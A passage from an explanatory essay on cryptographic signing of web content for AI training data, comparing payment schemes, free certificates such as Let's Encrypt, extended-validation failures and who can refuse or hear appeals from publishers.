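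Proof of authorship doesn't necessarily lead to payment. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, to settle a lawsuit over pirated copies. Only books registered with the US Copyright Office by certain deadlines qualified, so a signature alone would not have made an author eligible. That same year, the delivery network Cloudflare began testing a system that lets websites charge AI crawlers for each page. The crawler has to identify itself with a signature, but the website doesn't have to sign anything.

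The sums might also be too small for individual publishers to bother with. If a developer paid $100 million and divided it equally among the 3.87 billion documents in a corpus like Olmo 3's main mix, each would earn

$100,000,000 / 3,870,000,000 ≈ $0.026

A clinic with 50 articles would get $1.29, far less than the price of the cheapest identity certificate. Small publishers would probably need to sign through a shared service and negotiate as a group, as musicians do through collecting societies.

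The case for small AI developers is stronger. A newcomer can't afford to vet thousands of publishers, but a non-profit could do it once and release a signed dataset with the results. The Data Provenance Initiative has already traced the licences of 1,858 datasets, and nobody else has to repeat that work. But if the non-profit misses a poisoned page, every developer who trusts the dataset gets it.

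### What free certificates did for the web

Website owners went through a similar change. In the early 2010s, a certificate for an encrypted website usually cost tens of dollars a year or more, and the owner had to install and renew it by hand. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit issuer, opened to the public in December 2015. The owner runs a program that proves control of the domain, for example by placing a file at an address Let's Encrypt chooses. The program then receives a free certificate and renews it automatically. The owner doesn't need a registered company or a lawyer.

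The share of pages that Firefox users loaded over an encrypted connection rose from about 40 per cent to about 80 per cent over the next five years. This was partly because certificates were free, and partly because browsers started to label unencrypted pages "not secure". Let's Encrypt also depended on established firms. Large technology companies helped to pay for it, and an older issuer called IdenTrust vouched for its certificates until browsers accepted its own root certificate.

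Grove hopes C2PA will follow the same course, but SSL.com has matched Let's Encrypt only on price. Let's Encrypt also automated the check, so a blogger could qualify in minutes. C2PA still requires a legal agreement and a written security review for each product. These requirements are reasonable if a few hundred software companies meet them on behalf of millions of websites, and if the companies that small publishers rely on take part.

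Somebody could build a service that automatically issues identity certificates to publishers who prove they control a domain. It would accept almost every honest website, but also anyone who bought an expired domain, and cheap identities would make poisoning cheaper. Limiting the number of free certificates per organisation would help, because a clinic needs only one and a poisoner may need hundreds, but somebody would then have to check who is behind each organisation.

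#### The failure of extended validation

Extended-validation certificates were an attempt to sell stronger proof of identity. Issuers checked that a company legally existed and often charged hundreds of dollars a year. Browsers displayed the company's name beside the web address.

In 2017, the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company in Kentucky called Stripe, Inc, unrelated to the payments company Stripe, and got an extended-validation certificate in that name. He spent less than $200, including the cost of registration. Chrome and Firefox stopped displaying company names from such certificates in the address bar in 2019, after research found that users largely ignored them. Issuers still sell these certificates, but most websites have little reason to buy one.

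An automatic pipeline would not have the attention problem, since a program can read the name in every certificate. It would still have Carroll's problem, because two clinics in different states can legally have the same name. IPTC avoids this by refusing to list two organisations under one common name. That works for a short list of broadcasters but would be much harder for millions of small websites.

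### Who can refuse a publisher, and who hears the appeal

Since signing costs are falling, the power to refuse someone may matter more to small publishers than the price does. That power differs a good deal between the possible designs.

| Design | Who can lose out? | Where can they appeal? |
|---|---|---|
| One trust list, such as C2PA's | Issuers and makers of signing products | C2PA, or the dispute procedure in its contract |
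| Several competing lists, as with web browsers | Issuers, on one list at a time | The same list, or they can apply to another |
| Keys tied to domain names | Anyone who loses a domain or can't register one | The company that registered the domain, a dispute panel or a court |
| Open logs | Almost nobody | Seldom needed, because entry doesn't confer trust |

A company that objects to a decision by C2PA's steering committee can write to the chair, who considers the appeal with that same committee. Companies in the conformance programme also have a contract with a dispute procedure, but the clinic does not. If C2PA removed the clinic's plug-in from the approved list, the clinic could lose its trusted signature through no fault of its own, and could only complain to the plug-in's maker. IPTC deals directly with publishers and usually gives them 30 days to fix a problem before it revokes their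 status. It has also said it will not revoke certificates for editorial reasons.

Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla each keep their own list of the certificate issuers their browsers accept. Even a large issuer can lose their trust. In 2017, Google and Mozilla decided to phase out trust in Symantec, then one of the largest. Because a website needs a certificate that works in every major browser, each browser maker has close to a veto over issuers. Publishers of training data are in a better position, because an article that one developer rejects can still enter another's corpus.

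Tying keys to domain names is cheap and familiar, and the clinic already has a domain. But a registry can suspend the domain, and a government may be able to pressure the registry that runs its country's domains.

An open log such as Sigstore's accepts nearly everyone, but individuals normally sign in to Sigstore with an account from GitHub, Google or Microsoft, and Microsoft owns GitHub. Someone who loses that account also loses the signing identity tied to it. Logs are more useful for exposing bad decisions than for preventing them. If developers logged which publishers' keys they accepted and rejected, with a reason for each rejection, a clinic whose article was rejected could at least find out and know whom to ask.
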